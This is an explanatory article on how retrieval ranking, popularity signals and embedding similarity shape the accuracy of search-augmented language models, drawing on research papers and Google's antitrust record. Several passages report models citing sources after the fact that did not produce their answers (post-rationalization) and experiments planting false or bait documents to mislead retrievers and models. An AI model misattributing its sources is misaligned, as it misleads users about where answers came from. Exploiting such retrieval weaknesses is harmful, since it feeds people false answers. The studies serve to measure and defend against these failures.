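# How retrieval ranking affects the truthfulness of search-augmented language models

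## How a search-augmented model gets from a question to an answer

A search-augmented language model fetches documents, usually web pages, and takes them as input when writing its answer. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary results, work this way, as do ChatGPT and Claude when they search the web. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes AI Overviews as the first result that Google's 2.5 billion monthly users see.

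Without search, a model can use only what it learned from its training data, which ends at some date. Search gives it newer material and lets it cite sources. Search also makes the answer depend on a ranking, because thousands of pages may touch on a question and the model reads only the handful that a scoring system picks.

### From the question to the candidate pages

The correct answer to the question "How many times has Spain won the men's European Championship in football?" is four (1964, 2008, 2012 and 2024). Pages written between the 2012 and 2024 wins give the answer as three, which was correct at the time.

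The model first decides whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, describes a model that searches for changing information, such as news, prices and facts about organizations, and answers questions about established facts from memory. A count of titles changes every few years, so the model would probably search for it.

Next the model rewrites the question as one or more search queries. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual methods: rephrasing, splitting a complex question into smaller ones, adding related terms, or writing a hypothetical answer and looking for pages that resemble it. Google calls its version "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model might send separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. According to Anthropic, looking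 up a single fact typically takes one to three searches.

The rewriting model might turn the Spanish question into the queries "Spain European Championship titles" and "Euro 2024 winner". This rewriting is already a ranking choice, made by the people who trained the model. The first query will bring up general histories of Spanish football, many of them old, while the second is unlikely to bring up a page from 2016.

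*Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) divides the process into three steps. A rewriter turns the question q into a set of queries Q\*, a retriever uses Q\* to find a set of documents D, and a language model writes the answer a from q and D joined together. Web content can reach the answer only through D, and the rest of the answer comes from the user's question or the model's training.

Retrieval means finding candidate pages for a question in an index, a stored and searchable collection of documents. The index operator's crudest choice is which pages to include, since a page outside the index cannot appear in the results. Google's AI features, for instance, use only pages that its ordinary search could also show with a snippet.

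To find candidates among very many pages, the system needs a quick way to measure how well each page matches the query. It can match words or compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a neural network so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system computes the pages' embeddings in advance. When a query arrives, the system computes the query's embedding and takes its inner product with each page's embedding, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a query at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a page at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.6 against a page at (0, 1), so the first page ranks higher. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this method as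 the standard first stage. The score reflects what a text is about, so a page that says Spain has won three titles and a page that says it has won four can have nearly identical embeddings.

### Ranking, the cut and the citations

To order the candidates, many systems score them a second time with a reranker, a model that reads the query and one candidate together. A reranker is slower than comparing embeddings but judges relevance better. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) justifies the extra step by describing embedding similarity as only "a coarse proxy for relevance". Both stages score candidates for relevance. Web search companies add other signals, including popularity measures such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it.

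It is hard to tell from outside how much of a company's ordinary search ranking carries over to its AI answers. Google states that its AI features retrieve pages through its core Search ranking systems. But Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews on health questions cited only 44.4% of the pages in the ordinary top five, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) concluded that source selection is independent of Google's own ranking. Query fan-out could reconcile these findings with Google's statement, since the same ranking system will return different lists for different queries.

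The system then applies a top-k cut, which passes only the k highest-ranked pages or passages to the model. The *Systematic Review* gives three to five passages as typical. A small difference in score can therefore determine whether a passage reaches the model. If k is three, the fourth passage has no effect on the answer, even if it scored only slightly lower than the third, which enters the model's input in full.

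In commercial systems, the cutoff for which search results reach the model is less clear-cut. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search material, and restrict a search to up to 100 named sites or block up to 100. Anthropic lets the model write a short program that filters the results before they reach its input. Some models can also open a page in full or search again if the first results are poor, and when they do, the cutoff matters less.

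The system adds the surviving passages to the model's input alongside the question, and it also has to choose their order. The model then writes its answer and attaches citations. In an example from Google's Gemini documentation, the question is who won Euro 2024, and the sentence about Spain's record fourth title links to a page at uefa.com. Choosing which pages to cite is the last selection, and the reader sees only the cited pages. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites.

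### Ten pages, three of them wrong

Suppose a search finds ten pages. Seven list four titles for Spain, and three older ones list three. A very simple model receives only the top three pages and repeats whatever most of them state. The table shows the same ten pages ranked by incoming links, which favors pages that have had years to collect them, and by date. Each cell shows the number of titles listed on the page at that rank.

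| Place in the ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered by links | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordered by date | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the pages are ordered by links, the top three give the answers 3, 4 and 3, and the model answers "three". It gives the correct answer, "four", when the pages are ordered by date, although neither the model nor the web has changed. Changing how many pages the model reads can also correct the answer. If it reads the top five pages by links, more of them are right than wrong, and it answers "four".

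Picking three of the ten pages at random would mislead this model about 18% of the time, because 22 of the 120 possible selections include at least two wrong pages. A model that read one random page would be wrong 30% of the time, and a model that read all ten would never be wrong. On questions like this one, a ranker does harm if it misleads the model more often than random selection would.

Real models do not simply count how many pages support each answer, and they also draw on what they learned in training, but the pages they retrieve and the order of those pages still affect their answers. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions. They paired each question with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Average accuracy was 82.4% with no page, 91.6% with only the right page and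 42.5% with only the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. With both pages present, accuracy was 82.5% when the right page came first and 71.4% when it came second. Swapping the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model.

### Truthful, faithful and merely well cited

An answer is truthful if it is correct about the world, and faithful if the retrieved pages support it, whether or not those pages are right. In the links order above, the answer "three" is faithful but false. If a model read the same pages and still answered "four" from memory, its answer would be truthful but unfaithful. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on training models to be factual, uses the term "misleading override" for cases where a model had the right answer before it read anything and a bad page then led it to a wrong one. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats truthfulness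 and faithfulness as a trade-off. A model that defers to the pages repeats their errors, but one that ignores them misses the newer facts that were the reason to search.

Answers from deployed systems are often correct without being fully supported by the text they cite. At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that about 91% of 1,609 AI Overviews answered correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited text. This gap probably overstates the problem, because one unsupported side remark was enough to fail an overview, and Oumi checked claims against the text fragments that Google linked to, when Gemini may have read more. Google objected that the questions do not resemble real searches and that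 some of the reference answers are wrong. On health questions, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited page supported 56.7% of cited statements. They found no relation between that support and accuracy, which they graded against physician-written criteria.

A citation can also look right without showing where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model writes the answer first and then attaches a page that seems to fit. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the question again. The model gave the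 same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of claims followed the bait, compared with 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three models that other researchers had trained with rewards for right answers did no better overall. The models were small and were deliberately tricked, so these rates don't estimate how often the problem occurs in commercial search. Users do notice it there, however. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 21 experts interviewed complained that answer engines misattributed or misread the sources they cited. Citations are therefore an unreliable way to trace a false answer back to a ranking.

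### The argument in four premises

A common worry about AI search runs as follows.

1. Rankers reward something other than truth.
2. On some questions, what they reward favors false or skewed pages.
3. Models repeat what they are given with too little discount.
4. So ranking choices make answers false, and better ones would make them truer.

Read literally, premise 1 is hardly in doubt, since a false page can have links, traffic and similarity to a query. But the premise would be harmless if popular, well-matched pages were nearly always right, so the relevant evidence is how closely rank is related to correctness on questions with known answers. A strong relation would count against the worry, and so would signs that rankers already favor reliable publishers, as Agnoli and colleagues report that Google's ordinary search does for health.

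Premise 2 can be tested more sharply by checking whether, on some identifiable kind of question, wrong pages make up a larger share of the top k than of all the candidates. Few studies can measure this because someone would have to check every candidate page, so researchers usually rate the websites instead. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries and found that AI search linked more often than traditional search to both the 1,000 most visited sites and low-credibility sites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* describes the cited sources as credible. Both findings can be right, since the first compares AI search with traditional search and the second judges the sources overall. Neither establishes whether the particular pages were true or false.

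The useful experiments for premise 3 hold the question fixed and change the pages, as Han and colleagues did. A reasonable standard for judging "too little discount" is a careful human reader with the same search tool. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small invented webs and put one false article at the top of the first search results, while keeping all the true articles available. People's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, while the accuracy of GPT-5, a 2025 model, fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. GPT-5 barely searched more than it did without the false article (6.61 tool calls per question, against 6.45). The human sample was small, and a model has no memory of an invented world to check the false article against, so the drop on ordinary questions could well be smaller.

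The effect of evidence order varies between models, which weakens the premise as a general claim. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models were generally less sensitive than other models to the order of conflicting evidence. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B did better when the trustworthy source came before the untrustworthy one, GPT-4o tended to do worse, and o3-mini showed no clear difference.

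Premise 4 makes two claims, and the second does not follow from the first. Showing that ranking causes false answers requires rerunning the same questions through the same model with the pages changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) has a suitable design, using health questions for which both helpful and harmful web documents exist, but only 49 questions met that condition. False answers that arise after retrieval, when the model misreads good pages or adds its own claims, would be evidence against ranking as the cause. Oumi's figures give some reason to expect such answers. Correct overviews had about two supported claims for every unsupported one, while incorrect overviews had about equal numbers of each, so errors were associated more with departing from the cited text than with copying it closely.

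Showing that better rankings would make answers more truthful requires a separate experiment in which a specific new ranking raises accuracy across a broad set of questions. Sorting by date corrects the answer to the Spanish question, but it would hurt accuracy on a question where last week's rumor contradicts an old, correct reference page.

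## Popularity: what the word can mean and what ranking by it does

A page can be popular because many other pages link to it, because searchers often click on it, or because it belongs to a busy website. The subject of a question can also be popular, and so can an answer. Anyone who argues that popularity makes AI answers false has to specify which kind they mean, because the kinds don't always coincide and they affect the answer at different points.

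### Five kinds of popularity

| What is popular | Usual measure | Where it can affect an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The page, by links | Number of links to it, or PageRank | Ranking |
| The page, by clicks | How often searchers choose it | Ranking |
| The website | Traffic to the whole site | Ranking |
| The subject of the question | Wikipedia page views | What the model remembers from training |
| The answer | Wikipedia page views | The model's choice between possible answers |

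Only people who write web pages can add links, while anyone who searches can add clicks. A page about an embarrassing symptom may collect thousands of clicks and almost no links. Advertising sites, by contrast, have many links and few visitors.

Link counts match traffic well for the largest sites but poorly for the rest. Hindman's *Voice, Equality, and the Internet* compared links with visits by a sample of 60,000 internet users. The correlation was 0.70 overall (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.12 outside the 500 busiest sites.

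A website's traffic is also weak evidence about any one of its pages. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006) reports that Indiana University received 9.1 of every million page views on the web, and that only 2% of the university's views went to one department. A ranker that rewards the site's traffic therefore also rewards that department's pages for the 98% of views that went elsewhere on the site.

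The fame of a question's subject can also differ from the fame of its answer. "In what city was this person born?" can have a famous answer, such as Paris, even if the person is obscure. None of the five meanings of popularity is the same as claim frequency, the number of retrieved pages that repeat a claim.

### PageRank on four pages

PageRank is the best-known way of turning links into a score. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, explain the idea behind it: a link suggests that its author takes an interest in the page, and a link from an important page should count for more than one from an unknown page. Menczer, Fortunato and colleagues, in *Googlearchy or Googlocracy?*, credit the formula to Google's founders, Brin and Page (1998). In the usual notation it is

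PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/c(j)

N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page j that links to page i, and c(j) is the number of links on page j. The damping factor d is the chance that an imaginary surfer follows a random link on the current page instead of jumping to a random page from the whole web. PR(i) is the share of time the surfer spends on page i in the long run.

In an example with four pages and a damping factor of 0.85, page A repeats a popular myth and links to C. Page B has the correct account and links to A. C links to A, and D links to both A and B. Every page gets 0.15/4 = 0.0375 from random jumps, which is D's whole score because no page links to it. D splits its score evenly between A and B, so B's score is 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.0375/2, or about 0.053. The scores of A and C depend on each other, so the computer starts all four pages at 0.25 and reapplies the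 formula until the scores stop changing.

| | A (myth) | B (correct) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After one round | 0.569 | 0.144 | 0.250 | 0.038 |
| After two rounds | 0.388 | 0.053 | 0.521 | 0.038 |
| Final | 0.471 | 0.053 | 0.438 | 0.038 |

The myth page, A, ends with almost nine times the score of the correct page, B. B's link adds to A's score even though B's author may have linked to A to debunk it, because the formula counts every link as an endorsement. Most of A's score comes from C. If C's author linked to B instead, B would rise from 0.05 to 0.32 and A would fall to 0.33. One link from a high-scoring page can therefore raise a page's score more than many links from pages like D.

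PageRank was always only one part of Google's ranking. Cho and Roy wrote in 2004 that Google used over 100 factors, with PageRank at the core. The weight Google gives to links today is not public.

### Whether search entrenches popular pages

Search engines may also create some of the popularity they measure. When someone writing a new page searches for related pages and links to the top result, the link raises that result's score. If this feedback loop is strong, pages that become popular early stay popular, and a correct page published later may never reach the top k results.

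Cho and Roy looked for the loop in two copies of 154 websites, downloaded seven months apart. They sorted 7.8 million pages by the number of links each had at the start. The top 20% gained more than 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the top group already had far more links. The link counts of the pages just below it, between the 60th and 80th percentiles, grew faster in percentage terms.

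Cho and Roy also could not use the two copies to separate the effect of search from other reasons for linking, so they compared two mathematical models. In one, people find pages only by following links; in the other, only through a search engine that lists popular pages first. A new page took 60 times longer to become popular in the second model. Real users do both, so this is a comparison of two extremes.

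Hindman reached a similar view by studying the links between political websites. With two computer scientists, he collected about three million pages on six topics, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. On each topic, a few sites received most of the links. He argued that following links and using search engines both lead people to those few sites, and that rival ranking methods produce much the same order as PageRank. The concentration is clear, but it would also appear if people mostly linked to organizations they already knew from elsewhere.

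Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested the entrenchment argument against traffic data. If people only followed links, a page's traffic would be roughly proportional to the number of links to it, so ten times the links would bring about ten times the visitors. To predict the effect of search, the team combined two measured relationships. A page's position in the ranking varied as its PageRank to the power −1.1, and its chance of a click varied as its position to the power −1.6. Because PageRank is roughly proportional to links, multiplying the exponents predicts that traffic grows as links to the power of about 1.8, so ten times the links would bring about 63 times the visitors.

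The data from 28,164 sites showed nothing like this. Over the range where a power law fitted, the exponent was about 0.8, so ten times the links brought about six times the visitors. The team attributes this to people searching for specific things. A page about a rare orchid may be far from the top of the web as a whole but first among the forty pages that match a query about that orchid. The team's search model reproduced the observed curve when they added realistic numbers of matching pages.

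Their traffic figures came from users of a browser toolbar made by the company Alexa and covered all visits, including those that did not start from a search. The team also acknowledged other possible explanations. The title of an earlier version of the paper described the effect of search as "egalitarian", while the published title uses the weaker word "mitigation".

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Cho and Roy measured new links over time, while Fortunato and colleagues measured visits over a single three-month period. A heavily linked page can gain most of the new links and still receive fewer visits per link than a small page. If the explanation based on specific queries is right, query fan-out should reduce the advantage of popular pages, since each narrow query matches fewer of them. This effect should be weaker for questions about widespread myths, because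 so many pages match even a narrow query.

Germano and Sobbrio (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, give a condition for a rich-get-richer effect. In their model, a user's chance of clicking on a page is proportional to r^α × v, where r is the page's ranking score, v is how much the user would want the page if ranking played no part, and α is the user's attention bias. After each click, the search engine moves the scores a little toward the users' choices.

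Suppose two pages have the same content and scores of 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. If α is 2, the first page gets 1.5² = 2.25 times as many clicks as the second, the scores move toward that ratio, and the gap keeps widening. If α is 1, the ratio stays at 1.5. If α is 0.5, the first page gets only 1.22 times as many clicks, and its lead eventually disappears. Entrenchment in this model therefore requires an attention bias (α) above 1.

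A top-k cut resembles an extreme attention bias, but it can entrench the pages above the cut only if what the model reads affects later rankings. This could happen if people link to the pages that AI answers cite.

### How ranking by clicks can lift a few fringe sites

The loop described so far favors whatever became popular first, whether true or false. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) identifies a different effect, which favors views that only a few sites hold.

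Suppose 100 people search for a topic covered by 3 fringe sites and 17 mainstream ones. Fifteen people click only on fringe sites, 60 click only on mainstream sites, and 25 click on whatever is at the top. The fringe sites get 5 clicks each from their supporters, while the mainstream sites get about 3.5 each. A ranking by clicks puts the fringe sites first, so the 25 undecided people click on them too. The fringe view ends up with 40% of the clicks, although only 15% of people were looking for it. With 10 fringe sites and 10 mainstream ones, the fringe sites would get 1.5 clicks each and rank last, and their share of the clicks would stay at 15%.

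More generally, suppose M pages compete, M₁ of them belong to the smaller group, and moving up one place multiplies a page's chance of a click by β. The paper proves that the smaller group ends up on top when M₁ < M/(1 + β). With 20 pages and β at 1.22, the smaller group can have up to nine pages and still end up on top.

The proof assumes that the two camps of committed users are equally large and that most users have no preference. It also assumes that, if ranking played no part, a user with no preference would pick each kind of page half the time, however few pages of that kind exist. This last assumption gives the smaller group of pages an advantage it may not have in practice. In simulations that kept this assumption, the effect persisted even when seven times as many users preferred the larger group of pages.

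The team also ran an experiment in which 786 people each picked one photo from a list of 20 cat and dog photos, with the dogs starting at the bottom. When the order stayed fixed, dog photos drew 27% of the clicks if there were 3 of them and 44% if there were 17. When the list moved the most-clicked photos to the top, dog photos drew 71% if there were 3 and only 53% if there were 17.

Each of these figures comes from a single run with about 100 people, in which early clicks influenced later ones, so another run could have gone differently. Also, 55% of the participants called themselves dog people and 30% cat people. The photos that rose to the top were therefore the kind most participants already preferred, unlike a fringe website. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how much it raises the ranking of misinformation.

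If the mechanism operates on the web, removing some fringe sites could backfire. Their loyal readers would concentrate on the remaining ones and push them higher in the ranking, where undecided readers would find them. Germano and colleagues suggest that a ranker using clicks should correct for the number of sites in each group.

### Famous subjects

The fame of a question's subject matters mainly because models answer questions about famous subjects more accurately from memory. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured this with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions such as who directed a certain film, using monthly Wikipedia page views as the measure of fame. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, GPT-3 answered 19% correctly from memory. Much smaller models answered 15% to 16% correctly, so larger size helped only a little on obscure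 subjects.

The researchers then gave GPT-3 the top paragraph from a search of Wikipedia. This corrected a wrong answer on 17% of all the questions and made a right answer wrong on 10%. The gains were largest for obscure subjects, while for famous ones retrieval often made no difference or did harm. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped and 14% of those where it hurt, so the harm came mostly from paragraphs that lacked the answer. These results are not evidence that popular pages spread false claims.

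In an example from *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 correctly answered "Yale" when asked where George H. W. Bush was educated. When given a retrieved passage about his presidential library, which stands on the campus of Texas A&M University, it answered "Texas A&M University" instead. The model could make this error even if the passage were entirely accurate.

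The example also shows that a famous subject can have less famous facts. Bush was more prominent in Wikipedia than about 90% of the subjects in the question set, but the combination of Bush and his education ranked only around the 42nd percentile. Maekawa and colleagues found that this finer measure, which ranks the subject and the type of fact together, helped predict when a model could rely on memory. Large models often recalled well-known facts about little-known subjects.

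One response is to search only when the model's memory is likely to fail. Mallen and colleagues set a fame threshold for each type of question and used retrieval only below it. Their best system reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 percentage points above the best system without a threshold. These numbers are dated, since current models remember far more than GPT-3 and read more than one paragraph, but deciding whether to search still involves the same trade-off.

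### Famous answers

Models may also favor famous answers, regardless of how famous the question's subject is. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (August 2026). They kept each question and its right answer fixed and changed how famous the three wrong options were, again judging by Wikipedia page views. In one case, the right answer was Marie de' Medici, the second wife of Henry IV of France. The model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose his first wife, Marguerite of Valois, whose page gets more views.

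On 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with randomly chosen wrong options, 58.7% when all three wrong options were more famous than the right answer, and 67.3% when all three were less famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.4 points lower with the more famous wrong options than with the random ones, and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 5.6 points lower. All three models are more than a year old.

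According to the paper's abstract, models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the hardest condition, but that figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one set of questions. It counts how often the model chose either of the two most famous of four options, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. The right answer is also always the least famous option in that condition, so every mistake is a choice of something more famous.

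Accuracy is the better measure, and three famous wrong options barely changed it for the small open models. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% with random wrong options and 45.5% with three famous ones. The researchers suggest that very famous options can be easy to rule out when they have little to do with the question. One famous option alongside two moderately known ones had a larger effect, lowering Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 40.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.0% to 34.8%.

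The team also built a correction that lowers the scores of famous options. It raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points on four small models in the hardest condition, where it was bound to work well because penalizing fame directly favors the right answer. When the right answer was the most famous option, the correction added only about 2 points.

The models in this study answered without any web pages, so the results measure a tendency of the models, not an effect of ranking. This tendency could matter when retrieved pages disagree and one of the competing answers is much better known, but testing that would require giving the model those pages.

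### Popularity as evidence of quality

The best defense of ranking by popularity is that many people's judgments can be more reliable than one person's. Suppose that 101 web authors each decide independently which of two pages deserves a link, and that each has a 60% chance of choosing the better page. The majority will choose it about 98% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem. In *Linking as voting*, Masterton, Olsson and Angere (2016) proved similar theorems for the web. They showed that ranking by links reflects importance more reliably as the number of pages grows, provided that page authors link independently and have some minimal skill at choosing links.

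Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If 90 of the 101 authors copy the first author's choice, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no better than that author alone. Authors who find pages through a search engine also copy, though to a lesser degree, because earlier links determined what they saw. Masterton and Olsson conceded in *From impact to importance* (2018) that neither the 2016 model nor the standard rich-get-richer model satisfactorily justifies PageRank. They proposed models in which both popularity and importance attract links.

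The authors' skill matters as much. If each has only a 40% chance of choosing the better page, a majority of 101 independent authors will choose the worse one about 98% of the time. A myth that most people believe is such a case, and more endorsements make the result worse. A page can also be important without being true. An influential hoax, for example, may deserve many links from people who write about hoaxes.

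Links also take time to accumulate. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, by Pandey, Roy and colleagues, notes that popularity is a very weak guide to the quality of new pages and proposes making the ranking partly random to give them a chance. Old pages can rank too high because their links still count after the pages go out of date, as the older pages on Spain's titles did.

Germano and Sobbrio worked out that ranking by clicks leads more users to correct pages than a random order does if users have little preference for pages that confirm their beliefs and can usually tell which view most websites hold. When users strongly prefer pages that agree with them and websites are highly accurate, ranking by clicks can do worse than a random order. This is because a more accurate web has fewer wrong sites, so each one gets a larger share of the clicks from people who want to believe it.

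## Similarity: why a page that matches the question can outrank a page that is right

Unlike a page's popularity, its similarity can only be measured against a particular question. A ranker that ignores popularity can still put a wrong page first if that page is the closest match.

Suppose a fan page last updated in 2016 has the heading "How many European Championships has Spain won?" and the answer "Three". A newspaper's report on the 2024 final mentions the fourth title, but only in its ninth paragraph, so the fan page matches the query better even though its answer is now wrong.

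### How training decides what counts as similar

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, write the usual score as

s(q, d) = ⟨h_q(q), h_d(d)⟩

Here h_q and h_d are the networks that compute the embeddings of a query q and a document d, and the brackets stand for the dot product. Which texts score high together depends on how the networks were trained.

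Training often uses MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people labeled as relevant. For each query, the networks process one labeled passage (the positive, d⁺) and some others (the negatives, d⁻). The negatives often share many words with the query, but nobody labeled them as relevant to it. A common training objective is to make this quantity small:

L = −log [ exp s(q, d⁺) / (exp s(q, d⁺) + Σ exp s(q, d⁻)) ]

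If the positive scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0, the fraction is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, and L is 0.41. Raising the positive's score to 3 lowers L to 0.17. Training makes many small adjustments of this kind over hundreds of thousands of queries.

No term in the formula depends on whether a passage is correct. Truth can influence the score only if the people who label passages tend to choose true ones.

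During training, a retriever can also learn to score passages on features unrelated to relevance. If the passages labeled relevant happen to be more fluent than the others, giving fluent text a higher score lowers the training loss. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that such shortcuts can become part of the score.

### What the Google antitrust record documents

Companies rarely explain their retrieval systems, but an antitrust case forced Google to describe some of its own. In its September opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google uses a system called FastSearch to ground its Gemini models, which means giving them outside material to base their answers on. FastSearch produces a short, ranked list of web results using a set of ranking signals called RankEmbed. It is faster than Google's ordinary search because it retrieves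 fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality. Google does not use it for its search results page.

Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, explained RankEmbed to the company's expert witness on a call. Notes from the call, a trial exhibit titled *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), describe the method set out above, a pair of encoders followed by a dot product. According to the court, Google trained RankEmbed on search logs, which record what people clicked on, and on human raters' scores for search results.

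Nayak's notes describe RankEmbed as extremely fast and good on common queries, but sometimes poor on rare ones. Yet he had testified earlier that RankEmbedBERT, a later version, "particularly helped with long-tail queries", meaning rare ones. Both statements could be true, because RankEmbedBERT is one signal among many in ordinary search and could help with rare queries just by improving on older word-matching methods. FastSearch relies mainly on RankEmbed, so it has fewer other signals to correct RankEmbed's mistakes.

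Many searches use rare queries. The court cited a study of a year of desktop searches on Bing, in which more than 38.7% of searches used queries that had been entered fewer than 100 times.

Google reportedly returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for "did the Holocaust occur", then changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first. The notes don't explain the original ranking, but similarity probably contributed, because deniers write mostly about whether the Holocaust occurred and historians seldom write pages about that.

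Google's main defense against such pages is a separate quality score. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim says this score measures trustworthiness, depends mostly on the site, and hardly changes from query to query. The public record does not show whether FastSearch uses it.

### Whether links still matter

The court wrote about Gemini models in general, and Nayak's notes list only two products that use FastSearch: the Gemini app and Vertex AI, a cloud service for developers. The court did not find that AI Overviews use FastSearch or that they don't use links. Some marketers drew both conclusions from the opinion, for example in Search Engine Journal's *Google Antitrust Case*.

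Google describes AI Overviews differently, though the inference was understandable because they run on a version of Gemini. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, Google says an AI Overview starts with a normal search and a few fan-out queries, using the older retrieval and ranking systems. That agrees with what Google tells website owners. Marie Haynes, a search commentator who read the trial documents, concluded that they don't establish which system ranks the links in AI Overviews.

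Links could matter indirectly even for the Gemini app, because RankEmbed learned partly from clicks on Google's results pages, and links had helped order those results. Kim names links, page text and clicks as the three basic signals of relevance, and PageRank feeds the quality score. People tend to click on results near the top, so well-linked pages had more chances to collect clicks. Google's engineers corrected at least one early click signal for this effect, which may limit the influence of links. According to Nayak's notes, the embeddings also take account of unspecified "other signals" besides meaning.

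No one has published how large any of these influences is. The record also contains no comparison of how truthful Gemini's answers are when it uses FastSearch and when it uses full search. "Lower quality" refers to the search results. The Gemini app can also draw on parts of Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. The evidence is from 2025, when Google was already redesigning its search systems around language models.

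### Short texts, early mentions and exact names

Researchers can test open retrievers much more directly. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) turned facts from Wikipedia articles into questions. For each question, they built two documents that differed in one respect and compared the scores the retrievers gave them. Each test used 250 questions. In the four tests below, both documents contained the answer.

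| What differed | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Answer sentence at the start | Answer sentence at the end |
| Length | Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence plus the rest of the article |
| Wording | Same form of the name as in the question | Another form of the name |
| Repetition | Extra sentences that repeat the name | Extra sentences that don't |

If a score measured only whether a document answers the question, two documents that both answer it would get the same score. In a fifth test, the researchers replaced the answer sentence with another sentence about the same subject. Retrievers trained on labeled pairs generally scored the document with the answer higher, but often by a less consistent margin than in the tests of length, position and wording. Contriever, which was trained without labels, tended to score the document without the answer higher.

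The preference for short texts probably comes from compressing a whole document into one list of numbers. Some retrievers do this by averaging the lists for its parts. The document's score is its inner product with the question, so it equals the average of the parts' scores. Suppose a document has one sentence with the answer, which scores 0.9, and eight unrelated sentences, which score 0.1 each. The document scores (0.9 + 0.8)/9, or about 0.19. A one-sentence document that scores 0.6 will rank above it even without containing the answer. This is only an approximation, because real networks average words whose numbers already reflect the surrounding text.

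The researchers then combined the biases in pairs of documents. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title twice and said the game had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. Contriever scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% of 250 such pairs, and ReasonIR-8B, the best of the eight retrievers, did so in 8.0%.

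This setup is much harsher than ordinary search. Few real pages surround the answer with unrelated sentences, and systems that split pages into short passages reduce the problem. The test also compared only two documents, and a model that reads the top five passages could receive both. A reranker might correct the order, but the study did not test one.

To measure the effect on answers, Fayyaz and colleagues gave the documents directly to two OpenAI models from 2024. With the document that contained the answer, GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 88.0%. With the document that lacked the answer, accuracy was slightly lower than with no document. The researchers then added a sentence with a plausible but false answer to the short document. The retrievers ranked this version above the document with the correct answer every time, and it lowered accuracy further. The drop was 34%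 compared with no document, according to the paper's abstract.

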